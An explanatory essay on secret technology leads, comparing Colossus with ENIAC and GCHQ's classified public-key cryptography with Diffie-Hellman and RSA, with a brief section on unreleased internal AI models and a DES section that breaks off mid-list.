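# Secret technology leads in cryptography and defense, and what they suggest about hidden AI capabilities

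## What a secret lead is and how to measure one

A secret technology lead is an important capability that a group holds in secret and that outside experts in the same subject do not yet have or know about. Codebreaking agencies and defense contractors have held such leads several times since the Second World War. These cases raise the questions of whether a closed group can hide an important capability from outside experts for years, and whether to expect the same of AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The codebreaking cases are also more directly relevant to AI because AI companies have disclosed to the US government discoveries that weaken encryption now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms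 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

The open field includes researchers who publish and everyone who depends on their publications. The closed field includes people working on the same problems under government or company secrecy. Information moves mostly from the open field to the closed one, because a government codebreaker can read academic journals but an academic cannot read the codebreaker's files.

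In cryptography, the closed field has largely consisted of two signals intelligence agencies, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and America's National Security Agency (NSA). *100 Years of GCHQ*, by Cross, Cutter and colleagues, traces GCHQ to 1919, when Britain combined its army and navy codebreaking departments. The merged organization spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, and took its present name in 1946. The NSA was founded in 1952. Both agencies intercept and read foreign communications and protect their own governments' communications, so they have reasons to break ciphers and to build strong ones.

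### Three intervals

Popular accounts tend to give a secret lead a single length in years. That number can stand for any of three intervals.

The *knowledge lead* is the time between a secret discovery and the same discovery made independently in open research. It measures how far ahead the secret group was.

The *concealment period* runs from the secret discovery until the public learns that it happened. Laws, habits and official caution determine its length, and it can continue for decades after open researchers make the same discovery.

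The *replication lag* is the time between when a secret system first works and when a rival has a working equivalent. A rival may know that such a system is possible, and even roughly how it works, and still need years to build one, so this lag depends as much on money, factories and engineers as on ideas.

### Colossus and ENIAC

Colossus was an electronic machine that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against a German teleprinter cipher. Its predecessor, Heath Robinson, had to keep two loops of paper tape in step at high speed, and the tapes kept breaking. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office Research Station in London, proposed replacing one of the tapes with about 1,500 valves (vacuum tubes) that would generate its contents electronically. In *The COLOSSUS*, a history based on interviews with the engineers, Randell (1980) found no earlier British or American machine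 with nearly that many valves. Many people doubted that so many could work together, but Flowers knew from his pre-war work on telephone switching that valves mostly fail when they are switched on or shortly after, so he planned to leave the machine running.

His team built it in eleven months. It ran in their laboratory in December 1943 and attacked its first real message at Bletchley Park in February 1944. Ten were in use by the end of the war.

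ENIAC was long considered the first electronic computer. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built it with about 18,000 valves to calculate the paths of shells for the US Army. It began work in late 1945 or early 1946, and its makers showed it to the public on February 14, 1946.

Randell put Colossus "nearly two years" ahead of ENIAC, and that is the knowledge lead, with some qualifications. Colossus counted the results of true-or-false tests on streams of characters, while ENIAC did arithmetic, and neither could store its own program. But both were large, programmable electronic machines that worked reliably, which the sceptics had doubted was possible. Randell found no links between the two projects. ENIAC was also secret until its unveiling in February 1946, so the open field learned of the discovery only then, two years after Colossus attacked its first message.

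The length of the lead also depends on which events are compared. Flowers proposed his design in February 1943 and the ENIAC project began that May, so measured between plans, the lead was only about three months. Most of the two-year lead came from the British finishing a much smaller machine sooner. Comparing the first working machines seems fairer, since the open question was whether such a machine would run at all, but a two-year lead can exist with very little difference in ideas.

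The gap was so small partly because both teams had read the same literature. Flowers credited his understanding of electronic counting to a 1942 book by the physicist W. B. Lewis, and when he visited the Moore School in the autumn of 1945, he found Lewis's original counter circuit inside ENIAC. By then the Americans were already planning a successor, and according to Randell, the ENIAC group was the first to design a practical computer that could store its program. The British government kept Colossus secret for another three decades, although open research had already caught up and was moving ahead.

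That makes the concealment period the exception. The facts came out in pieces, so its length depends on what one counts as the public learning of the machine. Randell published a few of them in 1972 and asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to release more. Heath refused on the ground that the wartime operation "still has important current implications", according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. A popular book in 1974 then made Bletchley Park's codebreaking famous, and Randell tried again. *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams, 2018) reports that officials showed Randell photographs in July 1975, let him interview the engineers and cleared a paper for a conference at Los Alamos in June 1976, but he still could not say what the machine had been for. Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine* dates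 the first public identification of Colossus as a codebreaker to a BBC television series in 1977.

| Date | What became public | Years since Colossus first ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A few facts, in Randell's first paper | about 28 |
| October 1975 | Official photographs, with a caption confirming the machines | almost 32 |
| June 1976 | An account of the design, from Randell and one of the engineers | about 32½ |
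| 1977 | The codebreaking purpose | about 33 |
| 2000 | A 500-page technical report on the cipher and the attack | almost 57 |

The best end point is October 1975, when the government confirmed that the machines had existed. But New Atlas dated the disclosure to the 1980s, and GCHQ's press release for the machine's eightieth anniversary dated it to the early 2000s. Randell (2024), in *Colossus at 80*, a mailing-list exchange, gave a puzzled colleague the dates 1972, 1975 and 1976. Counting to October 1975, the concealment period was about thirty-two years, while the knowledge lead was about two. Anyone who concludes that Britain was thirty years ahead because it kept the first electronic computer secret for thirty years overstates the lead by a factor of about fifteen.

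ENIAC is a useful control for Colossus. It was a similar wartime military machine, but its makers announced it within months of getting it to work. Colossus stayed secret longer because the two governments wanted to protect different things. Officials let Randell describe Colossus as a computer well before they let him connect it with codebreaking, which suggests that the computing stayed secret mainly because it had been used for codebreaking.

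Outside experts noticed almost nothing in those thirty years. Flowers and a colleague, William Chandler, toured the leading American computing laboratories in the autumn of 1945 and met the designers of ENIAC, but could not mention their own machine, Colossus. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician on the ENIAC project, published a detailed history in 1972 in which they appear only as two more visitors, from the British Post Office. In the same book he marvelled that Britain could start so many good computer projects at once so soon after a ruinous war. Randell thought Colossus was an important source of that vitality, since several Bletchley Park veterans had gone straight into computer work, but Goldstine had no means of guessing this. When an audience full of computing pioneers heard about Colossus at Los Alamos in 1976, one member remembered seeing jaws literally drop.

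The replication lag is harder to establish. Randell's correspondents told him that some American codebreaking machines had matched or exceeded the electronic complexity of Colossus before the war ended, which would make the lag at most a year and a half. The clearest single case, a device with about 4,000 valves, began operating a year after the war, roughly two and a half years after Colossus. Both figures are for an ally whose codebreakers had close contacts in Britain, and a rival without such contacts might have taken longer.

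### Keys, ciphers and the word "broken"

The German machine that Colossus attacked, the Lorenz, was a *shared-key cipher*: sender and receiver hold the same secret key, and the key that scrambles a message also unscrambles it. In the Lorenz the key was the pattern of pins on twelve wheels, plus the positions from which the wheels started. As they turned, the wheels produced a stream of key characters *k*, and the machine combined each one with a character *p* of the message to give the transmitted character *c*:

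c = p ⊕ k

The operation ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Combining *c* with the same *k* restores *p*, so the receiver needs only an identical machine with identical settings. Modern computers often use a *block cipher* instead, which scrambles data in fixed-size blocks over several rounds, but the sender and receiver still need the same key.

Delivering that key is the weak point of every such system. The sender cannot transmit it over the line the cipher protects, because an eavesdropper would pick it up, so a courier or some other trusted route has to carry it in advance. The number of keys also grows quickly with the size of the group. If each pair in a group of *n* people wants a private key, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Armies and embassies could pay to deliver that many keys, but strangers on a computer network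 could not, which is why public-key cryptography mattered so much. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes the key that encrypts and keeps private only the key that decrypts.

*Cryptanalysis* is the study of how to break ciphers, and the attack on the Lorenz shows what breaking one means in the ordinary sense. In August 1941 German operators sent two versions of a long message with the same settings. Combining the two intercepted texts cancels the key:

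c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

This leaves two German texts combined with each other, which a patient expert can separate. John Tiltman did so and recovered almost 4,000 characters of key. His colleague Bill Tutte used them to work out the structure of a machine that neither had seen.

Each later message had its own starting positions, which Colossus helped find. Two of the twelve wheels had 41 and 31 positions, giving 1,271 possible starts for the pair. Colossus tried these starts against the intercepted tape and counted how often a chosen test came out false. With a wrong start, this happened about half the time, and with the right one, slightly but detectably more often. Staff then did much of the remaining work by hand to recover the message.

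Academic cryptographers use a much lower standard. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier considers a cipher broken once someone finds a weakness that takes less work to exploit than *brute force*, meaning trying every possible key. In his example, brute force would take 2^128 encryptions and a new attack takes 2^110. The attack is 262,144 times faster, so it counts as a break, even though a computer making a billion billion trials a second would still need about 41 million years to carry it out. A break may also require unrealistic amounts of other resources, such as 2^56 blocks of text for which the attacker already has both the original and the encrypted version. It may even work only on a reduced version of the cipher, and a result against eight rounds of a sixteen-round design is often publishable.

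Cryptographers count an attack that beats brute force as a break, even if it is impractical to run, because it shows that the cipher takes less work to attack than its key length implies. Schneier notes that most breaks start on weakened versions of a cipher and reach the full version later, sometimes after years. An academic break is therefore an early warning that gives users time to switch to something else.

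The two meanings of "broken" can mislead anyone measuring a secret lead. Suppose an agency can read messages in some cipher, and a university group publishes an attack on the same cipher that nobody could run. Both have "broken" the cipher, but they have not made the same discovery, so the time between the two dates is not a knowledge lead.

### Internal AI models

An *internal model* is an AI model that a company has trained and may use itself but has not released. Secrecy around these models is looser than it was at Bletchley Park. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders therefore know that these models exist and some of what they can do, but cannot test them. Colossus stayed secret for three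 decades after its lead had ended, whereas internal models are already partly known while their developers may still be ahead.

People usually quote the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. That gap is a release delay, not one of the three intervals. If a competitor has trained an equally good model and has not released it either, the company has no lead over that competitor, however long the delay is.

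Calendar time is also an awkward measure of a lead when a field's pace changes. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, observed that as progress accelerates, the same number of months between internal and public models covers a larger difference in ability. This is close to arithmetic. A two-year lead is a factor of two in a field that doubles its abilities every two years, and a factor of sixteen in one that doubles them every six months. Patel also expects the number of months to grow, because release requires safeguards, interfaces, legal work and arrangements with cloud providers, which all take effort away from a company's own research. This is a forecast, made in an essay arguing that companies should have to release their models before using them to build successors.

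## British public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman, 1969–1997

By the late 1960s, delivering keys had become a large expense for the British armed forces. Senior officers expected small, cheap radios to put every soldier in constant contact with a commander, and each link would need keys. At the beginning of 1969, the military asked James Ellis to look for ways to handle the problem, according to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protects British communications. He had come from the Post Office Research Station, where Flowers built Colossus.

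Over the next seven years Ellis and two younger colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, worked out much of what is now public-key cryptography, which they called *non-secret encryption*. Researchers in the open field credit the same ideas to Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, who worked together at Stanford, and to Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, whose initials gave RSA its name.

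### Ellis's existence proof

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled that everyone, himself included, had thought it obvious that a sender and recipient must share a secret. They reasoned that an eavesdropper who knew everything the recipient knew could read the message too. Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944, in which an unknown author suggested protecting telephone speech by having the recipient add noise to the line. Anyone tapping the line would hear speech masked by noise, but the recipient would know what noise had been added and could subtract it.

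Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, pointed out the strange result that an eavesdropper could connect an identical receiver at the same point on the line and still not understand the call. If he added noise of his own, he would only spoil the message and reveal himself. The sender needs no key, and the recipient's only advantage over the eavesdropper is that he takes part in the encryption.

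The Bell Labs method worked for analogue speech over short wires, and Ellis wanted to know whether anything similar could work for digital messages. He later wrote that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof took a few minutes. He treated a cipher machine as a look-up table listing the output for every possible input. Such a table may be far too large to build, but it completely defines what the machine does. His system used three tables and was meant to stay secure even if an eavesdropper had copies of all of them.

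1. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table, M1, and sends the result *x* to the sender.
2. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* together in M2, and sends back the result *z*.
3. The recipient looks up *k* and *z* in M3 and finds *p*.

The entries of M1 and of each column of M2 are in random order. The designer builds M3 from these two tables. For each *k*, he takes the column of M2 that belongs to the matching *x*, reverses it so that *z* leads back to *p*, and makes it column *k* of M3. The recipient knows *k*, so he can go straight to the right column of M3. The eavesdropper knows only *x* and *z*, so he must search either M1 for the *k* that produced *x* or a column of M2 for *z*. Because the order is random, he has to check the entries one by one, and for keys and messages of 100 bits each there are 2^100 of them. In today's terms, *x* is the public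 key and *k* is the private key.

Ellis anticipated the objection that it was cheating to give the legitimate users tables with 2^200 entries while assuming that an eavesdropper could not manage 2^100 look-ups. He replied that nobody was meant to build the tables. He used them to show that such a system involves no contradiction, so trying to prove non-secret encryption impossible would be a waste of time. He described this result as no more than an existence theorem. He thought the Bell Labs trick was the bigger step, since it had already disproved the general assumption that a shared secret was necessary.

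He also roughly understood that a practical version would need a process that anyone could run forwards but only someone who knew a particular hidden value could run backwards. His attempts to find one had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times". He said his number theory was weak, and he left the search to others.

### Cocks and RSA

GCHQ's experts confirmed that Ellis was right, but for more than three years they could not find a way to use his idea. In September 1973 Cocks arrived from Cambridge, where he had specialized in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's problem as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he solved it in half an hour. He did not know that anyone else had struggled with it.

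Cocks set out the method in a few paragraphs in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973. The method uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after a division. For example, 12 mod 5 is 2 because dividing 12 by 5 leaves 2.

1. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, making sure that neither divides the other minus one. He sends their product, n = pq, to the sender. The product is the public key, and the two primes are the private key.
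2. The sender writes the message as a number *M* smaller than *n* and sends C = M^n mod n.
3. The recipient finds a number *p′* for which pp′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by q − 1, and a number *q′* for which qq′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p − 1. Euclid's algorithm does this quickly.
4. He computes C^p′ mod q, which is the remainder of *M* on division by *q*, and C^q′ mod p, which is its remainder on division by *p*. Only one number below *n* has both remainders, and that number is *M*.

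If p = 5 and q = 7, then n = 35. To send the message 3, the sender computes 3^35 mod 35, which is 12. To decrypt it, the recipient first finds p′ = 5, for which 5p′ has remainder 1 when divided by 6, and q′ = 3, for which 7q′ has remainder 1 when divided by 4. The recipient then computes 12^5 mod 7 = 3 and 12^3 mod 5 = 3. The only number below 35 that has remainder 3 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 3, so the message is 3.

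This works because, by a theorem of Fermat's, raising a number to the power of a prime *q* leaves its remainder on division by *q* unchanged. Encryption raises *M* to the power *pq*. Modulo *q*, the *q* in that exponent has no effect, so *C* is the same as *M*^*p*. Raising *C* to the power *p′* then gives *M*^(*pp′*), and since *pp′* leaves remainder 1 on division by *q* − 1, the same theorem reduces this to *M*. Swapping *p* and *q* gives *M* modulo *p*.

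An eavesdropper sees *n* and *C* but needs the primes, so he has to factor *n*. This is easy for a small number like 35. For large numbers, Cocks estimated that the work of encrypting and decrypting would grow roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits, while factoring would take about n^(1/4) steps, or around 10^50 for a 200-digit *n*. He had found the kind of process Ellis had asked for, with the multiplication of two primes replacing the impossible table M1.

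Rivest, Shamir and Adleman reached almost the same system in 1977, except that they let the recipient choose the exponent. He picks a number *e*, finds a *d* for which de leaves 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), publishes *n* and *e*, and keeps *d* private. The sender computes C = M^e mod n, and the recipient recovers M = C^d mod n. With the same primes, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 24, so e = 5 and d = 5 will do, since 25 leaves 1. The message 3 becomes 3^5 mod 35 = 33, and 33^5 mod 35 is 3 again. (With such small primes *e* and *d* come out the same. With large ones they normally differ, and finding *d* from *e* requires the factors of *n*.)

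Cocks's method is the special case of RSA in which e = n. Ellis called the differences superficial but saw practical advantages in the MIT version. Encryption with a small *e* takes much less computation, and because encryption and decryption use the same operation, one piece of equipment can do both. Cocks's method decrypted with two smaller calculations, which was more efficient than the single calculation with *d*, and RSA users later adopted the same technique.

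### Williamson and the key exchange

Cocks explained his scheme to Williamson, an old school friend who had just joined GCHQ, in early 1974. Williamson did not believe it. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw, but found a different method instead.

Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dated 21 January, described an exchange in three passes. It is like posting a box back and forth while each side adds a padlock and later removes its own, with secret powers as the locks. The sender raises the message *A* to a secret power *k* and sends A^k. The recipient raises that to a secret power *l* and returns A^(kl). The sender then undoes *k* and sends A^l, and the recipient undoes *l* to recover *A*. Neither side needs the other's key, but together they transmit three bits for every bit of message, compared with two in Cocks's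 scheme.

Two and a half years later, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) described a simpler method. Both sides know a starting number *x*, which an eavesdropper may also know. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends x^a, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends x^b. Each raises what it received to its own secret power, and both get x^(ab), which they can use as the key of an ordinary cipher. With x = 2, a = 3 and b = 4, all modulo 11, the two sides send 8 and 5. The first computes 5^3 mod 11 and the second 8^4 mod 11, and both get 4. To find *a*, an eavesdropper has to work backwards from x^a, which nobody knew how to do quickly for large numbers.

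Diffie and Hellman published this exchange in November 1976, and it is now named after them. The only difference Ellis found was that they did the arithmetic modulo a prime, while Williamson allowed other finite number systems.

Williamson's note describing his version of the Diffie–Hellman exchange is dated 10 August 1976. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, and several other writers put this version in 1974, but Williamson's January 1974 note contains only the three-pass method. Ellis wrote that Williamson published the simpler exchange internally "much later than he thought of it" but did not give the earlier date. The idea may well be from 1974 or 1975, but the August 1976 note is the first written record of it. Diffie and Hellman had already given a conference paper that June proposing public-key cryptography without a working method.

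### The length of the lead

Merkle's work complicates the dates on the open side. By his own later account, he was a student at Berkeley in the autumn of 1974 when he thought of a way for strangers to agree on a key, but it was not published until 1978. One person sends out, say, a million small puzzles, each of which takes about a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. The other picks one at random, solves it and announces the serial number, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that serial number and has to solve half a million of them on average, which takes about 500 billion steps, compared with about a million for each user.

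Merkle's scheme is much weaker than Cocks's, and a determined government could probably do the extra work needed to break it. But two people could have used it, unlike anything in Ellis's 1970 report. If the discovery is that strangers can communicate securely without a shared secret, Merkle made it outside classified research less than five years after Ellis.

| Discovery | Secret date | Open date | Knowledge lead | Concealment period |
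|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 (Ellis) | Autumn 1974 (Merkle) or June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | Nearly 5 years, or almost 6½ | Almost 28 years |
| A working system based on factoring | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (RSA) | About 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| A working system based on secret powers | January 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years 10 months | Almost 24 years |
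| The simple key exchange | August 1976 on paper, possibly 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 3 months on paper, possibly over 2 years | At least 21 years |
| Digital signatures | No known secret work | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | None | None |

The third row is a looser match than the others because Williamson's three-pass method and the Diffie–Hellman exchange rely on the same hard problem but are different procedures. The leads mostly shrink down the table, with GCHQ furthest ahead on the idea alone, less far ahead on working methods, and possibly level by the time of the key exchange. In late 1977 Merkle and Hellman presented a public-key system based on the knapsack problem (choosing items from a list so that they add up to a given total). Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated this system, though it later proved weak.

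The open researchers seem to have had no help from classified work. Hellman told Wayner (1997), in *NY Times on history of public key crypto*, that he, Diffie and Merkle "were working in a vacuum". In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), Hellman recalled colleagues telling him that he was crazy to compete with the NSA, which had spent decades and a huge budget on the subject, and that the agency would classify anything good he found. NSA officials later pressured open researchers. The colleagues were right that a closed agency already had the main ideas, but open researchers caught up within a few years.

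The experts inside the agencies also misjudged how close open researchers were to a solution. In July 1976 Ellis, who knew the subject better than almost anyone and had the solution in his files, read the Diffie–Hellman conference paper and wrote a classified assessment of it. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history center, Ellis confirmed that the paper's abstract idea could work but thought Diffie and Hellman had little notion of how to achieve it. They found their key exchange about a month later.

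### Why GCHQ did little with it

GCHQ had the mathematics of public-key encryption for years but apparently built nothing important with it. Singh attributes this to the computers of the early 1970s, which were too slow to run public-key encryption in a reasonable time. Slow computers were certainly an obstacle, but Williamson's 1976 note suggests they were only part of the explanation. He estimated that an ordinary minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. That is slow, but 1,600 bits is enough to set up many conversations with a conventional cipher. He thought special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph, and he concluded that GCHQ could implement the method with existing technology.

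Williamson was less sure that it was safe. He had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that breaking it was hard. He admitted that the same was true of GCHQ's ordinary ciphers, but it still worried him. He also wrote that he lacked the background to follow the open literature on how much work a calculation must take, and he left one choice of numbers to someone who knew more number theory. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, saw this as a drawback of secrecy, which kept Williamson from consulting the world's best mathematicians as an academic with the same doubts could have. This seems right, because although nobody had a proof for RSA either, anyone could try to break it after 1977, and confidence grew as they failed.

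Schneier offered a different reason. An army is a fixed hierarchy, in which keys travel down the chain of command and soldiers rarely need to talk securely to strangers. He concluded that the British had not seen non-secret encryption as a solution to key management, and that digital signatures had not occurred to them. His claim about key management does not fit the documents. The military had gone to Ellis because of key distribution, and in his 1970 report Ellis called remote key setting a "very profitable use" for such a system. Williamson designed his exchange to produce keys.

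The second half is much better supported. A digital signature uses a public-key system in reverse. The owner applies the private operation to a message to produce a signature, which anyone can check by applying the public operation and seeing whether it recovers the message. Only the owner could have produced a signature that passes this test. Cocks's 1973 scheme is a special case of RSA, so it could have been used for signatures with no new mathematics. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman put digital signatures in the title of their 1977 paper, but none of the released GCHQ papers mentions the possibility. Ellis had started from the problem of keeping a message secret from an interceptor, and people within a chain of command had less need to prove to an outsider who had sent a message.

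Arms control was one area where governments needed digital signatures, because a monitoring station on another country's territory has to send readings that both sides can trust. GCHQ had discovered the underlying mathematics first, but Campbell reported that one of the leading designers of such systems in the United States, an ally, first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

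GCHQ's managers also decided against patents, because a patent would have revealed the work and it was unclear in the early 1970s whether a mathematical method could be patented. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public to block them, but his superiors refused. The company that sold RSA was bought for $200 million in 1996.

GCHQ may have used non-secret encryption in ways that remain secret, since Ellis wrote in his history that he would leave out specific applications. But Diffie remembered Ellis telling him that the Americans had done much more with it, and the open field was clearly ahead in using it.

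### From rumor to announcement

The NSA learned of the British work early. On 15 October 1976, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, assessed the damage from the Stanford publications in a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". Bomgardner reports that Arenth traced the version based on powers in a finite field to Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974. In the winter of 1979, an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, warned in an internal journal that the agency's technical advantage would erode as outsiders discovered ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us". The people responsible for the secret knew within weeks that public researchers had caught up, but they kept the British work classified for another 21 years.

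In the early 1980s Diffie heard that Admiral Bobby Inman, while director of the NSA, had claimed in a speech that his agency already had public-key methods. Diffie's inquiries led him to Ellis, whom he visited in Cheltenham in September 1982. Ellis had put off several requests to meet and had sought advice from GCHQ and the NSA. The NSA told him that Diffie was looking for snippets of information. They went to a pub, where Diffie drank three pints of strong cider, and Ellis had to walk him around the town and give him tea before he could drive.

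Ellis and Diffie left different records of what Ellis admitted. In the classified memo that Bomgardner quotes, Ellis wrote that Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and that he replied "that is what you did. Who said I did?" In Diffie's version, which Singh printed, Ellis paused for a long time, then said he did not know how much he should say, but "you people did much more with it than we did." Diffie's version seems more likely, because Ellis was reporting to his employers and had good reason to leave out such a remark, and because Diffie gave the press much the same line in 1997. Either way, Diffie came home believing the rumor and told Hellman, and for the next fifteen years two of the leading open cryptographers suspected what GCHQ would not confirm.

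Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh that GCHQ considered publishing in 1984, when it was starting to look for customers outside the military and diplomatic service and wanted some public credit. Then *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright, embarrassed the government, and the plan was dropped. Ellis explained in his 1987 history, which remained classified for ten years, that the custom was to reveal such secrets only after someone had clearly shown that there was nothing more to gain from keeping them. Under that custom, even a secret that was no longer useful stayed classified until someone decided to release it.

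A conference finally led GCHQ to disclose the work. In 1997 Cocks was due to present unclassified results on RSA in Cirencester to cryptographers, a few of whom knew that he had invented it. Policy required him to deny this if asked, and GCHQ preferred to let him tell the story. A GCHQ spokesman told Wayner that the release was part of the new Labour government's drive for openness, which is compatible with the first explanation.

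CESG put Ellis's history on its website on 16 December 1997, and cryptographers working in the open found it the same day. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, told a mailing list that it was without a doubt the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. He had occasionally heard "spook-types" use the term non-secret encryption, so the secret name had already leaked slightly. Cocks gave his talk on 18 December. Ellis had died on 25 November, before he could receive public credit.

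### Doubts about GCHQ's account

GCHQ based its claim to have invented public-key cryptography first on web pages it had typed up itself. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". CESG would not supply copies of the originals, so historians could not rule out that someone had altered the terms or dates to strengthen the claim. CESG told Campbell that the papers had not been edited, but they had certainly been miscopied in places. A reader in the mailing-list thread *Pre-cursor to Non-Secret Encryption* complained that retyping had added errors, such as turning "X to the power N" into "X N". The web version of Williamson's 1976 note allows 25 milliseconds for each basic step of the calculation, which would make his five-minute exchange take nearly four days. The figure only works in microseconds, so the typist probably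 dropped the Greek letter mu. These mistakes look like careless copying rather than tampering.

Better evidence has since come out, though it is stronger for some of the papers than for others. The evidence for Ellis's work is good. GCHQ released two of his 1970 papers when its director, Robert Hannigan, spoke at MIT in March 2016, as The Aperiodical reported. The scan of Ellis's report on digital encryption has "SECRET" marked on its pages, and its text matches the retyped version apart from scanning errors. The evidence for Williamson's first paper is Arenth's memo, which referred to it in October 1976, before RSA existed and before anyone at GCHQ could have known that the subject would be worth a lot of money.

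Cocks's date has the weakest support, though his discovery was probably the most impressive of the three. Williamson's January 1974 note cites Cocks's paper by month and correctly describes its rate of transmission, but that note also survives only as a retyped text. According to *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013), a secret NSA review of 1986 also cited all three men. This rules out the possibility that the story was invented for the press in 1997, but the review came nine years after RSA, so it cannot establish that Cocks's work dates from 1973. Still, backdating the work would have required Ellis to put a false account in a classified history ten years before its release, and Cocks and Williamson to repeat it to Singh. Diffie, who had more to lose than most, accepted that the British claim was correct in substance.

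### Claims that the NSA had it first

The case for an even earlier American discovery rests mostly on remarks by former officials. According to Bellovin's *NSAM 160*, Inman claimed that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, which would mean about 1966. According to Campbell, Inman said the early 1970s. The difference matters because GCHQ could have shared the British work with its closest ally in the early 1970s. Inman never substantiated either version.

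The most specific claim came in 1993 from Jim Frazer, who had recently retired from a senior position at the NSA. At a conference, he traced the agency's invention of public-key cryptography to National Security Action Memorandum 160, which President Kennedy signed on 6 June 1962. The memorandum concerned locks to prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons in Europe. Gustavus Simmons, an expert on nuclear weapons control, nodded vigorously. But Simmons had just told the same audience that he learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American* and immediately rewrote a lecture because the idea mattered so much to his field.

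Matt Blaze then obtained the memorandum from the Kennedy Library, along with a partly censored paper by the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Nothing in the released text describes public-key cryptography. Bellovin noted that a conventional cipher is enough to arm a weapon. He suspected that the officials had also wanted proof of who gave the order, which a digital signature could provide. The sentence suggesting this sits between the two largest censored passages. Even if he was right, a need for signatures in 1962 doesn't show that anyone knew how to make them. Bellovin made a similar point to Wayner in 1997, when he said that the memo had probably got people asking the right questions.

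Bellovin also mentioned the STU-III, a secure telephone that the NSA developed using public-key methods. He had heard that the project began in the mid-1970s, which would suggest that the agency had started studying the mathematics some years earlier. The earliest date he could find in print was 1983, six years after RSA became public. When the historian David Kahn asked the NSA to declassify its files, a staff member replied, according to Wayner, that "the guys who did this" were not willing to give interviews yet. The phrase could refer to people who invented public-key cryptography or to people who studied it after hearing about it from Britain.

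Arenth's memo is evidence against an early American discovery. He was writing for the NSA's files about the loss of a secret, and in Bomgardner's summary he credited Williamson and mentioned no earlier work at the NSA. Arenth may not have had access to such work. But Bomgardner, writing for the agency's history center decades later, also credited the secret discovery to GCHQ alone.

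## Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard, 1973–1994

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a block cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. Banks also adopted it, and it became the most widely used cipher in the world. Its designers had strengthened it against *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack that open researchers did not publish until 1990. Unlike GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography, which was kept entirely secret, the full DES design was published in 1975, and only the reasons for the parts that resisted the attack stayed secret.

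### From cash machines to a federal standard

DES began with an order for cash machines that Lloyds, a London bank, placed with IBM. A thief who tapped the line to a machine could record the message authorizing a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, which Horst Feistel, a German-born physicist, had designed at its research center in Yorktown Heights, New York. A product group in nearby Kingston, led by Walter Tuchman, reworked it with help from Yorktown mathematicians. One of them, Alan Konheim, later told the story in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*.

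In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, publicly invited designs for a standard cipher. It received nothing usable, so it tried again in August 1974, and IBM submitted its cipher. According to Smid and Branstad in *The Data Encryption Standard*, the Bureau had little expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. The Bureau published the complete cipher for comment in March 1975 and issued it as a standard in January 1977.

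DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves of 32 bits and runs them through 16 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Expand the right half from 32 bits to 48 by copying some of its bits.
2. Combine these with 48 bits taken from the key, using the ⊕ operation.
3. Split the result into eight groups of six bits and look up each group in its own *S-box* (substitution box), a fixed table that gives four bits in return.
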